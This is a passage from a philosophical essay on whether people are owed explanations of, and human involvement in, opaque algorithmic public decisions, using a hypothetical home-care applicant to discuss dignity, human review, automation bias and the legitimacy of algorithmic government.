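Ana gets 10 + 1.0 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 11 hours. A generic explanation lists the facts by weight and is the same for everyone, so it would mention heart conditions first and stairs last. A specific explanation multiplies each weight by the person's own value. For Ana, the stairs then count for more than her heart, because few applicants live so high up without a lift. She can also see that the office thinks she gets more unpaid help than most people. If she actually gets one standard deviation less than average, that term changes from −1.5 to +1.5, and she should get 14 hours.

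The table would be enough for Ana to find the mistake, but it does not justify reducing her hours because a neighbour helps her, or setting the weight at 1.5 rather than 0.5. A table like this would also be harder to produce for a model made of 500 decision trees, in which the effect of the stairs can depend on everything else in her file.

The argument from trust applies better to credit cards than to home care. Kim and Routledge accept that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where nobody needs to ask for consent. A local authority may have legal power to use Ana's records without her consent, and she can hardly refuse if she needs help with washing. The argument from self-advocacy is stronger here because it concerns institutions that people cannot leave.

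Kim and Routledge argue that a firm's readiness to explain gives people an assurance that nothing else can. They say a promise of compensation is not enough, because people who can't find out what a firm did with their data may never learn that they have a claim. But an independent auditor with the power to inspect the model and order payments might find out for them. People would then need some reason to trust the auditor, though that may be easier than checking the model themselves.

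### Human decisions are opaque too

People routinely accept decisions from others whose minds they cannot inspect. Vaassen reports an argument by Zerilli and colleagues (2019) that human decision-makers and bureaucracies can be as complex and mysterious as algorithms. A hiring committee may say that a candidate's references were unconvincing without describing what went on in its members' brains. If that explanation is enough from a committee, demanding more from a machine looks like a double standard.

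Even the committee's stated reasons may be unreliable. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) mentions psychological research that casts serious doubt on people's ability to observe their own reasoning. That research grew out of experiments in the 1970s on patients with divided brains. People can also lie about their reasons. The Dutch nurses who disagreed so widely about the same written case could presumably each have defended their number, but their reasons can hardly all have been good.

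The objection is correct that nobody needs a complete account of the mechanism behind a decision. Ana doesn't need to know how each of the 500 trees works, just as she doesn't need to know how an official's neurons work. But the arguments from self-advocacy and life-steering don't require a complete account, and they apply equally to people and machines. Josef K.'s persecutors are human, and a committee that kept its criteria secret would leave the student as helpless as GOV-1 does.

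Vaassen also cites Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), who take the other side and argue that a double standard would be justified. Grant and colleagues suggest some reasons for one. A single model can do the work of many officials, so some writers think it should meet a higher standard, but others disagree. Secrecy can also serve a purpose for people that it doesn't serve for machines. Jurors deliberate in private partly so that nobody can manipulate them, and software that replaced them would not need that protection. Grant and colleagues add that if human judgment and black boxes are both opaque, an office has a reason to avoid both and look for an interpretable model.

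Machines are also easier to test than officials. An office can run its model on Ana's file again with only the neighbour removed and see whether the hours change. It cannot repeat the official's decision in the same way, because she will remember her first answer and may want to appear consistent. It therefore seems reasonable to demand better causal explanations from software, because they are easier to produce. Officials, however, are often better at justifying decisions. An official can usually say why a neighbour's help should matter, while the output of a model that only returns numbers contains no reasons.

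### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine provides the most persuasive examples of decisions that people accept without a full explanation. Grant and colleagues and Vaassen both report London's (2019) point that many common treatments work by mechanisms that neither doctors nor researchers fully understand, and that doctors often can't explain how their diagnostic methods work. Doctors have no duty to tell patients what nobody knows. Most patients would rather have a treatment that has proved reliable than a less effective one that somebody can explain.

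But doctors who cannot explain how a drug works can still justify prescribing it. Ana's doctor can tell her that, in trials, people with her condition did better with the drug than without it, which is a reason for her to take it. Office B could similarly say that its model had agreed closely with independent assessors in a thousand test cases. That would help to justify using the model, but it would do less to justify Ana's eleven hours, because the assessors might have known about the neighbours in those cases, whereas her file is wrong about hers.

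The comparison also depends on being able to measure success. Researchers can count how many patients survive, but a trial of office B's model would need a reliable measure of how many hours people need. If the office tested the model only against its own past decisions, a good result would show that the model matches those decisions, even if the office habitually gave people too few hours.

Ana is also in a better position with her doctor than with the authority. She and her doctor both want her to be well, she can refuse the drug, and she will probably notice if it makes her ill. The authority has a budget to protect, and she can't refuse its decision and still get the care. If it gives her eleven hours when she should have had fourteen, she may put it down to ordinary stinginess. London's argument is strong where these differences are small, as they may be for software that reads scans.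 But when an office has to divide scarce help among people who disagree about what is fair, a good test result leaves much of Ana's question unanswered.

### What the office itself has to understand

A judge who decides on bail by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant, even if she tells him exactly what she did. Grant and colleagues use this example to show that transparency cannot be all that matters. In their view, the judge fails to give the defendant due consideration, which means using a procedure that responds properly to a person's moral claims about how the decision should be made. They also doubt how far duties of transparency extend, since employers, for example, have no legal duty to explain the logic of their hiring decisions and arguably no moral one.

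Their argument is about black boxes, which they define by three features. Such a system can represent a very wide range of relationships in the data, it uses a great many facts about each person, and nobody is in a good position to know what rules it follows. That makes it hard to fulfil what they call duties of evidential consideration, which govern how an office finds out the facts:

- **Using accurate methods.** A flexible model can learn accidents of its training data. One tool for screening job applications learned to favour people called Jared, presumably because the company that supplied the data had once had a star employee of that name.
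- **Attending to available evidence.** Suppose a defendant has a long criminal record and a neurologist testifies that a brain tumour, since removed, caused his behaviour. A risk score with no place for this evidence will still be high, and it would be unfair for the judge to rely on it, however accurate the score is on average.
- **Ignoring evidence that it would be wrong to use.** Amazon withdrew a recruitment system after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". A model can also work out someone's sex or race from other facts after engineers have deleted those entries.

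Knowing how a system generally behaves does not remove these risks. Grant and colleagues imagine a system that rates everybody called Aloysius as extremely likely to reoffend. The name is so rare that an accurate summary of the system would leave this rule out, but the rule would be just as unfair to people called Aloysius. This is a problem for Vredenburgh's proposal to require high-level descriptions.

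Duties of practical consideration govern what an office does with the facts once it has them. An employer that has promised someone a new post wrongs that person if its hiring system gives the promise no weight. Suppose Ana's authority closed her day centre and promised her two extra hours of care to make up for it. Office B's model has no field for promises, and its designers could not have listed in advance every claim of this kind that an applicant might have.

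Grant and colleagues also think that people are sometimes owed "agential consideration", meaning that a moral agent must think the decision through and take responsibility for it. They imagine software that replaces a jury by predicting perfectly how each member would vote, using the same evidence and the same rules of reasoning. They think this would be wrong even if the court published everything about how the software works, because no fellow citizen would have taken responsibility for convicting the defendant. This objection would apply to a simple model as much as to a black box, and having an official approve every result without thinking would not answer it.

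On this account, the office has to understand the decision, but Ana does not. To respond to her claims, the office must know which facts its system uses and how. An office that understood its system well, visited Ana and kept its promises could give her due consideration and then send a letter containing only a number. That letter would not help her plan for next winter, and she would have to trust that the office had been so careful.

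The duties also count against some transparent systems. For example, Office A's points table ignores the three flights of stairs, even though this evidence in Ana's favour is readily available. Grant and colleagues accept that a procedure with such a fault may still be the best overall. Similarly, their reasons against black boxes are strong, but other considerations can outweigh them.

### When an unexplained decision might be acceptable

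Explanations could be valuable without anyone having a right to them. *No right to an explanation*, a paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research, argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. It denies the right even to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, which is what Ana most wants from the office. If that is correct, an office may wrong nobody by not explaining its decisions, even though explaining them would be good.

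On a less sweeping view, people have a claim to understand decisions about them, but stronger considerations can override it. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, include information among the resources people need to live autonomously. They describe the duty to respect autonomy as weighty, so only something weightier can override it. Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, accepts that opaque systems in principle erode autonomy but holds that the lack of an explanation can sometimes be justified. Other writers condemn such systems as an attack on dignity. Lara traces their view to particular interpretations of three criteria, which he calls agential, justificatory and normative, and argues that other interpretations make the demand for transparency more flexible.

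How flexible the requirement to explain decisions should be depends on what people get in return. Suppose Ana leaves hospital and an assessor can't visit for three weeks, but Office B can give her provisional hours of care within a minute. An unexplained number is then clearly better than no care, and the assessor can replace it with an explained one later. It would be much harder to defend an unexplained number that stood for five years and that the office had adopted only to save the cost of a visit. Ana would then be giving up her ability to correct the decision and plan around it for the authority's benefit.

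How much she loses from opacity also depends on what else the office provides. If she can see and correct her file, she has less need to know how the model used it. If the office guarantees her hours for two years, she can plan without knowing how they were decided. These measures address some of the reasons for giving her an explanation. They do not meet her claim to a say in what the rules should be, because she cannot argue against a rule that nobody can state.

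### What people's preferences can show

It might seem simpler to ask people how much they care about explanations. Vaassen cites research in which people trusted decisions more when a plausible explanation came with them, and earlier work suggesting that people take a distinct pleasure in grasping an explanation. But neither finding shows that anyone owes them one. The finding about trust is even a reason for caution, since a false explanation can be plausible too. An office could make its applicants more trusting and more satisfied by sending them well-written letters that had nothing to do with how it decided. (Whether explanations help people to judge a system's results is a separate question.)

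Preferences are better evidence for some steps in the arguments than for others. The right Vredenburgh defends has to protect an interest that many people share, without imposing burdens that anyone could reasonably reject, so it matters whether people would use an explanation and what they would give up for it. If hardly any applicants wanted to know how the office had set their hours, even after learning how they could use the information, the interest would look less important than Vredenburgh supposes.

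But a majority cannot decide this for everyone. Suppose that 80 out of 100 applicants would give up explanations in exchange for slightly more accurate hours. Most of them would gain a little, but the few with a serious mistake in their files would lose the means of finding it, and they did not know they would be among those few when they answered. Ana still has a claim to correct the entry about her neighbour, even though most other applicants' entries are right.

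People's answers will probably also depend on which decision they have in mind. A patient with a suspected tumour may care most that the diagnosis is correct. Someone turned down for a job may want to know what to do differently next time. Ana is in both positions, because she needs the right number of hours now and will have to apply again when her health changes. An authority could let applicants choose between a quick result from an opaque model and a slower assessment with reasons. Those who chose the quick result would give up only their own explanation, but the choice would be fair only if they could change their minds after seeing the result.

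## Whether dignity requires a human decision-maker

Suppose engineers give office B a perfect model. Ana gets fourteen hours of care, which is the right amount, and an accurate explanation that she can check line by line. Nobody at the office has read her application. On one view, the office has still wronged her because no human made the decision.

The philosopher John Tasioulas (2024) opens *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* with a passage from Plato's *Laws* that compares two kinds of doctor. The doctor who treats slaves hurries from one to the next, prescribing treatment without listening or explaining. The doctor who treats free people learns from the patient, explains the illness and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Plato's speakers much prefer the second doctor. But software can now ask a patient questions, explain its results and wait for consent, so the comparison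 leaves open what a human would add.

### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka gives an answer in five steps:

1. Some decisions affect a person's fundamental interests, especially life and liberty.
2. Respect for that person's dignity then requires a moral agent who appreciates what the decision will mean for this particular life and takes responsibility for it. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight".
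3. An AI system cannot do this.
4. Leaving the decision to an AI system therefore denies the person recognition respect, even if human experts would have decided the same way.
5. It also degrades the people who hand the decision over, because they lose moral capacities and stop feeling responsible for their society.

The second step requires more than having someone to blame when things go wrong. Susienka thinks a man sentenced to life in prison deserves a judge who understands what that means for him and tells him so herself, even if the sentence is correct. A clerk who reads out a computer's result does not meet this requirement, because she has not made the judgment her own.

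In support of the third step, Susienka says that AI systems lack self-consciousness, emotions and a human body, and do not share the vulnerability that makes compassion possible. A judge knows that she too could lose her freedom or her health. Susienka accepts that AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that this amounts to taking moral responsibility. Even a machine that could take such responsibility would not have the obligations people have to one another.

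The fifth step draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracy depends on people's sense of "effective responsibility" for how they live together. Officials who apply a rule to real people also have to keep considering whether the rule is good. An official who has to tell Ana in her kitchen that the points table doesn't include her stairs has a reason to ask for the table to be improved.

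Susienka limits the argument to high-stakes decisions where somebody already has a duty to the person affected, as judges have to defendants, doctors to patients and citizens to one another. She leaves the exact boundary to public debate. She also allows that AI might sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have faced bias in human courts might prefer an AI judge. Ana's case is near the boundary. The authority has a duty to her and her health is at stake, but a cut from fourteen hours to thirteen is far less serious than a life sentence.

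The second step is the hardest to defend. Susienka's argument is supposed to hold even when a human and a machine produce identical results, so it cannot depend on an official who appreciates the stakes noticing things that a machine misses. It has to depend on the relationship between the official and the person affected. If a widow learns that software wrote and sent a friend's letter of condolence, she has lost something, however good the letter was, because she wanted her friend to be sorry. This reasoning is plausible for judges and doctors, but less convincing for a tax office, from which few people expect any feeling.

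### Tasioulas and Huq on a right to a human decision

*Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas, 2022) compares cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. Patients may care only that a diagnosis is accurate, not whether a human or a machine made it. Using a robot judge seems to sacrifice something even if its sentences are less biased than a human's, because it has no share in human solidarity and cannot answer for its decisions as a fellow citizen can. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, similarly suggests that a jury trial helps a community recognise the human toll of judging, even when a judge alone would have reached the same verdict.

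The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, by contrast, would accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do, because "what matters is the result, not the process". Tasioulas replies that people often have reasons to care about how they reach a result. For example, people have reason to choose their own spouse, even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better. He then asks whether only a decision-maker who can weigh reasons and act on them can fully respect that ability in others. He concludes, more cautiously than Susienka, that the losses are real but do not show that AI could never properly replace a judge in any context.

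A right to a human decision can take several forms. A white paper from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI (2024) proposes a "qualified" right, which would bar AI from some decisions and let people opt out of others or appeal against them. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, divides the right similarly and reports that governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed a right of this kind. Ana could live under a law that kept models out of care decisions, ask for an official from the start, or appeal to an official after the model had given her eleven hours. An appeal fits Susienka's argument badly, because nobody takes responsibility for the hours of an applicant who is too tired or timid to complain.

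Susienka lists the legal scholar Aziz Huq as another defender of the right, but Huq (2020) argues against a general one in *A Right to a Human Decision*. Huq notes that people choose a model's goals and training data, so every machine decision involves humans at some stage. He argues that the right is therefore meaningful only if it requires a person to consider the individual case after the machine has classified it.

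Huq then questions whether dignity favours human decisions. In a system that handles huge numbers of cases, the official may rank people in a hurry and may take a dislike to them. The people being ranked also have to reveal their failings to a powerful stranger. Ana might rather fill in a form about how she washes than describe it to a visitor. People may hope that a human will show mercy, but Huq notes that nobody is entitled to mercy, so it is a poor basis for a right. He suspects the wish for a human may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which the next generation might not share.

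Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would include audits and repairs to the whole system. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reads him as saying that people should insist on better decisions, whether from humans or machines.

Much of Huq's case rests on accuracy, while Susienka's argument assumes that the machine is already as accurate as the experts, so both could be right. Ana may lose something when no human decides, but that loss may be worth accepting if human officials make many more mistakes than the machine.

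### The people harmed by avoidable human error

Human decision-makers can make many mistakes. Tasioulas cites a study of the American asylum system, which assigned applications to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. Refugees whom the first judge wrongly refused would find little comfort in knowing that a moral agent had taken responsibility for the decision.

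Replacing a model with human decisions can also make outcomes worse. Huq describes how pressure from residents led Flint, Michigan, in 2018 to replace a highly effective learned model for finding dangerous water pipes with human choices that found far fewer of them. He also cites an estimate that using a model instead of judges at domestic violence hearings could halve the rate of repeat offending among the people released, from 20% to 10%. In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel finds it odd that lawmakers insist most on a human where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works well there.

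If officials got 150 out of 1,000 care decisions wrong and a model got 100 wrong, a right to a human decision would give all 1,000 applicants a person who took responsibility, but it would also give 50 more of them the wrong number of care hours. Those 50 could reasonably ask why they should be worse off for the sake of everyone else's recognition, and some of them might miss meals because they received too few hours.

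In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023), Solove and Matsumi argue that human flaws don't justify turning to machines, because decisions about people involve distinct emotional and moral considerations. Tasioulas adds that some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. When several values conflict, as in a bail decision, there may be no single best answer, and two judges who differ may both be within the acceptable range. Reasonable disagreement could excuse a gap between thirteen hours and fourteen, but hardly one between 5% and 88% among cases randomly assigned to judges.

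Dignity may also be a reason to prefer an automated decision-maker. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that automated systems can promote freedom and equality because they remove officials' discretion, and with it one person's power over another.

Whether a human should decide seems to depend on how much more accurate the machine is and on how mistakes affect people. If an official makes slightly more mistakes than a machine about hours, and the office can correct them next month, Ana might well choose the official. But if using a machine would prevent many deaths or wrongful refusals of asylum, it is hard to see how respect for the people affected could require leaving the decision to a less accurate human.

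### Whether an official can own the decision

An official who must decide forty applications in an eight-hour day has twelve minutes for each. She may sign Ana's form without thinking about Ana, and the decision would then fail Susienka's own standard even though a human made it.

A defender of the argument can say that this official is failing in a duty she could meet with more time, and that Ana can reproach her for indifference but could not reproach a model. That difference is real, but it doesn't change how the office treats Ana this year. A right to a human decision does little for applicants without a right to some of that human's time. If a model settled thirty routine applications, the official would have forty-eight minutes for each of the other ten. More people would then get careful human attention than under a rule that gave everyone twelve minutes with a human.

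It is also unclear whether anyone can take responsibility for a decision without understanding the reasons for it. An official who receives only the number eleven can take responsibility for relying on the model if she knows how often it is wrong and for whom, but she cannot sincerely tell Ana that eleven hours is right for her.

Wood and Rebera are more hopeful. Writing mainly about soldiers, they argue that people of good character and trained judgment can use opaque systems responsibly if they know enough about how the systems behave. In one of their examples, an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human checks the video, sees no weapon and prevents a tragedy without needing to know why the system made the mistake.

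The example works because the human had evidence of her own. An official who had visited Ana could likewise adopt the model's fourteen hours as her own decision, since she could defend the number from what she had seen. But an official who knows that much could nearly have decided without the model, so the office saves less time the better she can defend the decision herself.

Officials have their own interest in making decisions. Tasioulas describes a concern that judges would lose skills if they only discussed decisions and never had to make them. They would also become worse at noticing when the software was wrong. A little experimental evidence supports this. In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute gave volunteers a simulated medical task and help from a biased AI system. The volunteers followed its bad advice and kept making the same errors after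 the researchers removed the system.

Officials need practice to keep their skills, but that is a poor reason to give an applicant a worse decision. An authority could instead have officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the model's result, which would also provide a check on the model.

### How people experience machine decisions

Binns and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments on how fair people found automated decisions, such as those about loans and insurance. Participants worried about arbitrary results, generalisation from other people and indignity. The paper's title, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, expresses one common complaint. Some participants, whom Huq quotes, thought it unfair for an algorithm to make any important decision from past data. A better explanation may do little to remove this objection, since the style of explanation mattered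 mainly when participants saw several styles and could compare them.

Formosa and colleagues (2022) tested dignity more directly in *Medical AI and Human Dignity*. Participants read about a medical decision that varied in three ways: whether a human or an AI system made it, whether the result was good or bad for the patient, and whether it concerned a diagnosis or the allocation of scarce resources. Participants generally preferred human decision-makers and found AI dehumanising. But whether they thought the treatment respectful depended more on who made the decision in the case of diagnoses, and more on whether the patient got what they needed in the case of scarce resources.

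Home care is a scarce resource, so this result suggests that Ana might mind being refused care more than having a machine make the decision. The result also fits poorly with Tasioulas's view that patients may not care who makes a diagnosis. However, people who read a short story about an imaginary patient may react differently from people who are ill, and their answers could change as such systems become familiar.

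These reactions, like people's preferences about explanations, cannot settle what an office owes Ana. Susienka mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans said they would support replacing some legislators with AI. She takes the result as a reason to ask how people came to trust one another so little. Someone who thinks that dignity depends on whether people feel respected would have to give more weight to the support respondents expressed.

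### When a human reviews the machine's result

Most institutions try to avoid choosing between a human and a machine decision-maker by having a person review the machine's output. A story that Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil illustrates the case for this. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it.

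But reviewers may simply agree with the machine. *Trust and Reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) found that people followed advice because they knew it came from an AI system, even when it contradicted the other information they had and their own assessment. Training does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which doctors trained in the use of AI received advice from a chatbot. Those whose advice contained some deliberate errors diagnosed less accurately than those whose advice had none. Both groups had the chatbot's help, so the trial does not show how well they would have done alone.

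Reviewers who disagree can cause trouble too. Huq cites studies in which probation officers overrode the predictions of risk assessment tools and made them less accurate overall. He also describes what happened after 2005, when the US Supreme Court let federal judges depart from sentencing guidelines that had previously bound them. Differences between judges grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. (The growth alone does not show which sentences were wrong.)

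A simple condition covers both problems. Let e be the share of cases that the machine gets wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and w the share of correct results that they spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. If reviewers correct 40 of those mistakes but spoil 45 of the 900 correct results, 105 applicants end up with the wrong hours. When a model is right 90% of the time, reviewers reduce the number of errors only if they are more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong result as to spoil a right one. If they approve everything, the review changes nothing. This test treats all mistakes as equally serious, so a review that prevented a few disasters could be worthwhile even if it added some small errors.

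Reviewers are most likely to meet the condition when they have information that the machine lacks. An official can phone to find out whether Ana's neighbour has moved away, whereas a probation officer who overrides a risk score is guessing about the future.

Huq also objects to reviewing only the cases that people appeal. Those who appeal may be the people with money, education or confidence rather than those with the strongest claims, and the official has no sure way to tell honest claims from false ones. An office could meet part of this objection by phoning every applicant whose hours it plans to cut.

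In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that promising it makes things worse by giving governments an excuse to adopt faulty algorithms. Green would require an agency to show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it proposes. The public could then examine and reject the plan. The law often requires much less. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* observes that European data protection law gives people a right to human review without saying how to judge its quality.

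A plan for unemployment benefits in Nevada shows how working conditions can push human reviewers to agree with software. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), the software would read the hearing transcript and evidence and draft a ruling, which a human referee would check. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agreed would sign the draft, but one who disagreed would have to revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. Such investigations could usefully reveal faults in the software, but referees with five minutes for each case may also learn that it is safer to sign.

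If the ruling is wrong, the referee takes the blame because she signed it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas the human operator of an automated system protects the system by absorbing the blame. Susienka quotes a 2019 Council of Europe report by Karen Yeung, which warns that such people are often "largely totemic" and have only partial control. The referee does carry a kind of weight, but it is the opposite of what Susienka wants, because the referee answers for a judgment she never really made.

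Review at office B would therefore have to meet some demanding conditions to be more than a formality:

- The reviewer needs evidence that did not come from the model, such as a visit or a conversation with Ana. Ideally she should write down her own estimate before she sees the model's.
- She needs enough time to consider that evidence.
- She must be able to change the result without a penalty, and her managers must not judge her by how often she agrees.
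- She should give reasons of her own for the final number, and change the number if she can find none.
- The office should test the review as well as the model, for instance by slipping in applications with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch and how many correct results they spoil.

Meeting these conditions costs money, and an office that bought its model to save money will be tempted to skip them. It may be better to review 100 cases properly than to spend five minutes on each of 1,000, as long as the office tells the other 900 applicants that no human has checked their result.

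## Living under systems that nobody understands

Like the local authority, Ana's bank, pharmacy and energy company may use adaptive systems, and some of those systems will deal directly with each other. Each organisation might explain its own decisions well without anyone understanding how the whole arrangement works. But nobody fully understands the economy, and most people live with that fairly calmly. Perhaps they could live with incomprehensible AI in the same way.

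### How prices replace understanding

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, explained how people can depend on an order that none of them understands. He was arguing against central planning, which assumes that one authority could collect all the relevant facts and work out the best use of every resource. Much useful knowledge is about a particular time and place, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics lose this knowledge, much as Nguyen says data leaves out context.

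Decisions therefore have to be left largely to people on the spot. They also need to know something about the rest of the world, but Hayek thought they needed very little. In his example, tin becomes scarce and its users have to economise, but it makes no difference to them whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

Suppose a cannery can pack soup in tins at 10 cents each or in jars at 11 cents. A tin mine on another continent floods, and the cost of a tin rises to 12 cents. The cannery switches to jars, which leaves more tin for firms that have no substitute. The extra demand for glass raises its price a little, so some users of glass change their plans too. Thousands of firms adjust in the right direction, though hardly any of them have heard of the flood.

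Hayek called this a marvel and noted that the people involved "usually do not know why they are made to do what they do". He thought much of language and inherited custom worked similarly. He quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do "without thinking about them".

The price system is a serious problem for a broad version of the third premise. It adapts to millions of local circumstances, and no one can follow it from beginning to end. If dignity required people to understand every process that shapes their lives, every market economy would violate it.

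Ana's situation is different, though, because the cannery sees the new price and makes its own decision, whereas the office makes the decision about Ana. Hayek valued the price system partly because it lets people choose their own pursuits and use their own knowledge. The contrast is weaker for someone too poor to buy the soup in either container, since the price leaves her no real choice. But she can at least see the price, and the next customer is charged the same.

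Language models weaken one of Hayek's reasons for leaving decisions to people on the spot, because they let a central office use letters as well as statistics. But Ana will include in her letter only what occurs to her. An official might find out about the neighbour only by asking who had bought the biscuits.

### AI models as social technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, extend this line of thought to AI. They argue that large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered, and that it is a mistake to see the models mainly as intelligent agents. Prices, election results and gross domestic product are "lossy" summaries, which leave out detail that nobody can recover from the summary. A language model is a lossy summary of an enormous body of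 text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, and on the judgments of people paid to rate the model's answers.

This makes AI more familiar but doesn't make it safe. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks followed the economy through a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instabilities that led to the crisis were building up. Language models have blind spots too. They tend to be least accurate about situations that are rare in their training data, so an applicant with an unusual combination of problems has more reason to worry than most.

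The comparison also fits some kinds of AI better than others. Farrell and colleagues were writing about systems that summarise and generate text, and they accept that future systems might be more like agents. Unlike a price, an agent can make plans. Software that a company leaves to negotiate with suppliers for weeks at a time looks more like an employee than a library catalogue.

### What people had instead of understanding

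People put up with markets and bureaucracies without needing to understand them, because they can read the signals that concern them and often go elsewhere if they get a bad deal. They can also rely on rules that apply to everyone, and vote for change when things go wrong. Adaptive AI affects each of these differently.

A price is a good signal partly because every buyer sees roughly the same one. If software sets a separate price for each buyer, the cannery can't tell whether its price rose because tin is scarce or because the seller worked out that the cannery can afford more. Office B's eleven hours is an even worse signal, because Ana can't tell from it what she should do. AI could also give people much more information than any price does. For example, a chatbot could tell Ana that the office needs a doctor's note about her fall. But an authority may lose nothing if its chatbot misleads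 her, whereas a seller who sets a price below cost loses money.

People need to understand very little about a service to leave it. A customer can stop going to a bad baker without knowing anything about yeast. But Ana cannot leave her local authority, and changing banks achieves little if both banks rely on models that make the same mistakes. Even *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay that sketches a good future with AI far more capable than people, predicts that many people will be unhappy about AI but see no point in opting out, like people who complain about smartphones and keep using them.

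General rules could survive better. A parliament could forbid any system to count a person's postcode against them, and everyone would understand that rule even if every applicant's result were different. An inspector could test for direct breaches by changing only the postcode, much as the Lighthouse journalists did with gender in Rotterdam. The test would miss some breaches, because other facts can stand in for a postcode. The rule would also depend on inspectors much more than a speed limit does, because an applicant could not spot a breach alone.

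Bad care decisions are harder to correct through politics than rising bread prices. Voters notice when bread doubles in price, whatever they think caused it. A bad care decision affects one household, which may assume that its case is unusual, so thousands of similar mistakes can pass unnoticed unless somebody counts them. Even visible problems take work to correct. Print eventually got libel law and peer review, and markets got deposit insurance and securities regulators, but Farrell and colleagues stress that this took sustained effort from people inside and outside those industries.

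Correcting a system also means learning from its failures, and the philosopher Eric Schliesser thinks language models make this harder (*On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, 2026). He uses "Humphreys opacity" for cases in which the person responsible for a process can't survey its steps in time. For example, a ruler who can't be everywhere appoints officials, but he can't see what they are all doing, so he has to appoint auditors as well. Schliesser argues that managing this kind of ignorance has been part of the art of government since the eighteenth century, and that language models make an old problem worse rather than creating a new kind.

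His example of learning from failure is an air crash. Investigators recover the flight recorder and may reassemble the wreckage in a hangar. They may guard against a possible cause in future simply because they can't rule it out. With a language model, they may be able to establish that its output contributed to a disaster, but not be confident about what inside the model led to it.

One reader, D. S. Battistoli, commented that the comparison between AI and bureaucracy fails here, because a ruler can at least send an auditor to ask officials what happened, and no auditor can do that with a model. Another reader pointed out that people can explore a model's strange behaviour by writing related test questions. Models are easier to test than officials, but tests show only what a model does in the cases somebody thought of, while an official may tell an auditor about something nobody thought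 to ask about.

### Whether opaque government can be legitimate

Because a government can compel people, it needs a right to exercise power. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher asks whether government by algorithm undermines that right. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms collect and organise the data for public decisions and so limit how people can take part. These algorithms can work inside an ordinary bureaucracy, so the term does not imply that machines have seized power.

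Danaher separates two complaints about such systems, that organisations collect people's data covertly and that the reasons for decisions are beyond human understanding. Better privacy law could deal with the first without resolving the second.

His argument is modelled on one by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts:

1. Some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure led to them, and a procedure's legitimacy depends on reaching the better ones.
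2. Some people are better than others at recognising those outcomes.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have most of the power.

Estlund sees rule by an elite as a threat, because anyone who judges government by its results seems forced to accept it. The same reasoning applies to algorithms if they are better than people at finding tax fraud or distributing care. Each decision to hand a task to an algorithm may be sensible, but people could end up with a government they can neither take part in nor understand.

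Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure, because judging by results alone would make cruelty to witnesses acceptable whenever it made verdicts more accurate, while a purely procedural test would let a respectful process justify terrible decisions. Algocracy therefore involves a real loss, even where it brings benefits. He is pessimistic about what to do, because he thinks resisting such systems would be morally undesirable and accommodating them satisfactorily would be hard.

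In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. This is a useful correction because it directs attention to what people lose in practice, such as the chance to correct a false record. Volkov also argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force. But the authority that bought Office B's model still has obligations to Ana, even if the model has none. The argument would matter more in a society where no human authority remained behind the algorithms.

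The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimate" in a different sense, to describe power that the people living under it widely believe those in charge exercise rightfully. He calls opacity a defect of legitimacy however accurate the system is, because even a correct decision looks arbitrary to people who can't learn the reasons for it. He also separates legitimacy from alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right objectives. The public could still reject a perfectly benevolent system's right to decide.

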